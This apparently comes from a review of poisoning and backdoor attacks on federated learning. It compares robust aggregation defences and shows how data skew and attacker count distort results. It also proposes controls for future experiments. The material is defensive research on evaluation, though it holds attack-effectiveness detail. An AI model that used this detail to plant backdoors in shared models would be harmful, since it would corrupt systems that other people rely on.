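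The researchers say this is because most rounds include no attacker. If 0.01% of contributors are attackers and the server picks 50 contributors per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But an attacker who can send any update needs only one round to ruin a plain average, and over the experiment's 500 rounds the server would pick at least one attacker in about 92% of runs. The reported accuracy is the highest the model reached during training, which may have been before the server first picked an attacker, so the final model could be much less accurate.

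Norm bounding, a defence that takes little computation, closes most of this gap. It shortens any update that exceeds a set length and then averages as usual. At the realistic shares, norm bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to 1 point or less on all three datasets. Limiting how many examples each contributor may use also made false data almost harmless.

These results don't extend to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their experiments and noted that simple label flipping can plant one despite strong defences. Lai and colleagues found that backdoor attacks succeeded about 80% of the time with 1% of contributors compromised, but Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only 0.01% realistic for attackers who control updates.

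In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of plain averaging on data from about 342,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. An attack meant to reduce accuracy had no effect when fewer than 2% of users were malicious. At 2%, a round of 50 users includes one attacker on average, so a scarcity of attackers can't explain the result. The reason could be that the attack was milder than an arbitrarily large update, or that the server used an optimiser that rescales each step.

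The ten hospitals differ because one malicious hospital is already 10% of the federation. For federations of up to about 100 organisations, Shejwalkar's group argued that false updates are unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They did not test this judgement about incentives. They did test false data from the organisations' own customers or patients, using 50 organisations, and found no effect on accuracy even when the false data were concentrated in a few of them.

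All the attacks in the audits described here were simulations. The data of deployed systems are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets. Simulations can show what an attacker who controls a given share of the contributors could do, but not how often anyone has tried, or managed, to poison a deployed system.

### Easy datasets and easy splits

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. About half gave every contributor data with the same distribution, and 30% relied on MNIST, on which even weak defences can work. Only 20% used FEMNIST, which comes divided by writer. About 40% tested only simple attacks, and just 4% reported results for individual contributors.

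The group then reran three defences with 20% of contributors malicious. With several local steps per round, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and on pictures of clothing, but none on FEMNIST. The researchers attribute the failure on FEMNIST to honest updates varying more when each contributor is a different writer. But FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of ten, and the test had 300 contributors instead of 100, so differences between writers may not be the only cause.

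Khan's group came closer to isolating the effect of the split by dividing the same clothing pictures in two ways. The first, which the FLTrust experiments also used, divides contributors into groups, one per class, and gives each group extra pictures of its class, so contributors in the same group have very similar data. The second is a Dirichlet split. The table gives the accuracy of the trimmed mean in per cent.

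| Division of the pictures | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, weakest skew | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Groups, strongest skew | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86 | 59 | 27 |

At the strongest skew tested for each split, the attack reduced accuracy by three times as much under the Dirichlet split as under the grouped split, although the model without an attack was slightly more accurate under the Dirichlet split. A defence tested only on grouped contributors could therefore look much safer than it is. Label skew may not explain the whole difference, however. Khan and colleagues' plots of the two splits for CIFAR-10 show about 500 pictures for each grouped contributor, but very unequal numbers for the Dirichlet contributors.

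### Defences that change rank

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of reruns in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and with data divided either evenly or at α = 0.5, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The table shows some of the results on MNIST when contributors took one step per round. Attack success is averaged over seven attacks that involve poisoned data, and rank 1 is the lowest attack success among the 17 defences and plain averaging.

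| Rule | Attack success, even (%) | Attack success, α = 0.5 (%) | Rank, even | Rank, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignGuard | 10.0 | 54.9 | 1 | 11 |
| Bulyan | 10.6 | 22.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Auror | 13.4 | 67.7 | 6 | 18 |
| FLTrust | 20.1 | 20.4 | 7 | 1 |
| FoolsGold | 58.4 | 21.7 | 12 | 2 |
| Plain averaging | 77.7 | 62.5 | 15 | 15 |

Auror assumes that honest updates agree and rejects the minority that differ, so with skewed data it did worse than no defence. FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption and penalises updates that are alike, which suits skewed data better. However, its second-place ranking is misleading because its accuracy on ordinary digits was only 62%, compared with 95% for plain averaging.

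The ranking of defences also depends on the training method. When contributors took several local steps per round, skew moved SignGuard up from eighth place to fourth, although attacks against it still became more successful. Auror fell from third to fourteenth. The averages also hide differences between attacks. Across all the defences on MNIST, with one step per round, skew raised the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 50% to 90%, but lowered that of a backdoor whose trigger was divided among attackers from 45% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of skew on data poisoning remains unclear. They tested only one level of skew, so their results cannot show a trend as skew increases.

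*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, had already found that the training method matters. It ran about 1,500 trials of six robust rules against attacks on accuracy. One rule, DnC, had withstood 20% of contributors being malicious in its original tests, which used one step per round. With 20 local steps on the clothing pictures, it failed when only 5% of contributors trained their models in the wrong direction. Other attacks became weaker with local steps, so neither training method is safer in general.

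Li and colleagues also found that a defence can appear to fail for another reason. Four of the six rules failed on the clothing pictures when a tenth of contributors sent random noise, because the honest contributors' gradients had grown out of control. Standard measures to stabilise training reduced the problem. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, an attack that hides within the normal variation of honest updates was much more effective at α = 0.1 than with milder skew.

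Mistakes in code can also distort comparisons. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that valid inputs cannot have, and that correcting this made the attack much weaker. Qin and colleagues found that skew greatly weakened A3FL under plain averaging. If they used the same code, those experiments need repeating with the corrected version.

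Dao and colleagues also list design differences that make published results hard to compare. Studies use values of α from 0.2 to 0.9. They also differ in whether attackers are forced into every round or selected at random, and in whether all attackers share one dataset or each has its own. How data is divided among attackers has received little attention, but Dao's group found that it greatly affects how well attacks that manipulate updates work and how long their backdoors last. This supports the earlier explanation of why skew helped attackers in some studies and not in others.

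### A backdoor that seemed stronger because it had more attackers

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious contributor trains on one piece of a trigger, and the finished model responds to the complete trigger. The original study reported that this worked better than a single attacker with the complete trigger. But it compared four attackers with one, so the benefit could have come from splitting the trigger or from having more attackers.

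Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, examined 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. They then made this comparison in 875 runs, 20 of which did not finish. The main tests had 100 contributors, with data divided at α = 0.5, and compared three versions of the attack: a single attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers with the complete trigger, and the same four attackers with one piece each. All three versions used the same contributors, data and selection order.

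Adding attackers raised attack success in every repetition of all 30 settings, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. The largest increases came from tests with 14 attackers; with four attackers, the largest increase was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers could tune their training equally with and without splitting. Whether splitting helped the attack depended largely on where the pieces were in the picture.

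Lian and colleagues also approximated the original study's set-up. A hundred rounds after the attack, the success rate for four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger was 8.5 points higher than for a single attacker, which reproduces the published advantage. But when all four used the complete trigger, their success rate was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. A single attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger. The published advantage therefore came from sending four poisoned updates rather than from splitting the trigger.

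Tuning produced another false effect. On small networks, the split trigger at first did up to 56 points worse than the complete one, because the researchers had chosen how long the attackers trained to suit the complete trigger. When each trigger had its best training length, the split trigger did slightly better.

Each setting had only five repetitions, and the researchers added many of the tests after seeing the main results. Even so, the increase from extra attackers is too large and consistent to be plausibly due to chance. The main experiments used a single value of α, so they do not show how differences between contributors affect the attack.

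### What else changes with α

Experiments that vary α have a similar problem, because α can change the attacker's resources along with the honest contributors' data. Suppose ten contributors share 10,000 pictures, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, and one contributor chosen at random is malicious. In the version of the Dirichlet split that Li and colleagues used for *Blades*, the experimenter draws the contributors' shares of each class separately. With n contributors, the attacker's share of any one class averages 1/n and has a standard deviation of

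√( (1/n)(1 − 1/n) / (nα + 1) )

The table gives the average and standard deviation for n = 10.

| α | Attacker's share of the target class | Attacker's total number of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% ± 3 | 1,000 ± 94 |
| 1 | 10% ± 9 | 1,000 ± 286 |
| 0.1 | 10% ± 21 | 1,000 ± 671 |

If the server weights contributors by dataset size, an attacker whose dataset is one standard deviation below the average at α = 0.1 has about 3% of the weight, and one whose dataset is one standard deviation above has about 17%. If both mislabel the same fraction of their pictures, the larger attacker also plants about five times as many false labels. An attacker whose pictures mostly belong to the target class already has few others to mislabel. Attackers' average resources are the same at every α, but their average success may still change, because doubling an attacker's resources need not double its success.

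Giving every contributor the same number of images, as Hsu's group did, removes differences in dataset size, but the attacker's mix of classes can still vary.

Clean accuracy can also change with α, and a less accurate model assigns more pictures to the attacker's target class by mistake. If a model without a backdoor spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 1.1% of pictures from other classes to the target class at 90% accuracy and 4.4% at 60% accuracy. The rate could be far higher if the model mistakes pictures for the target class more often than for other classes.

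### Controls for testing the effect of data differences

To attribute a change in risk to differences between contributors, a study should vary the honest contributors' data and the attackers' data separately. The simplest design tests all four combinations of similar or skewed honest data with balanced or skewed attackers' data. The number of attackers, the rounds they join, their weight in the average and the number of poisoned examples should be the same in all four.

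An attacker with skewed data can have as many poisoned examples as one with balanced data, but not as wide a variety. Lian and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because a piece of a trigger covers fewer pixels than the whole trigger. They ran one comparison with equal numbers of poisoned examples and another with approximately equal numbers of trigger pixels. A study of skew could likewise run separate comparisons for number and variety.

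Researchers should give the attack and the defence equal tuning at every level of skew. At each level, they should also run training without an attack to measure clean accuracy and how often the trigger produces the target class by chance. If an attack fails against a defence, the shares of honest and malicious updates that the defence accepted show whether the server rejected the attack or it failed for another reason. Researchers should report results from the final model, both for each contributor and on average.

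Each value of α needs to be tested on several random divisions of the data, not just by repeating the training on one, because a single division may happen to give the attacker an unusually useful mix of classes. In one of Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu's tests, attack success had a standard deviation of 21 points. If the standard deviation were that large at each of two levels of skew, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 13 points with five independent runs at each level, and about 7 points with 20.

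Natural splits have no α to vary, but researchers can remove the differences between contributors in stages. If handwriting data are divided by writer, for example, they could first shuffle the examples of each class among the honest contributors. Each would keep its dataset size and class mix but lose its personal style. They could then shuffle all the honest examples regardless of class, keeping only the dataset sizes. If the attackers' data stay the same throughout, the first change in attack success measures the effect of style and the second measures the effect of class mix.
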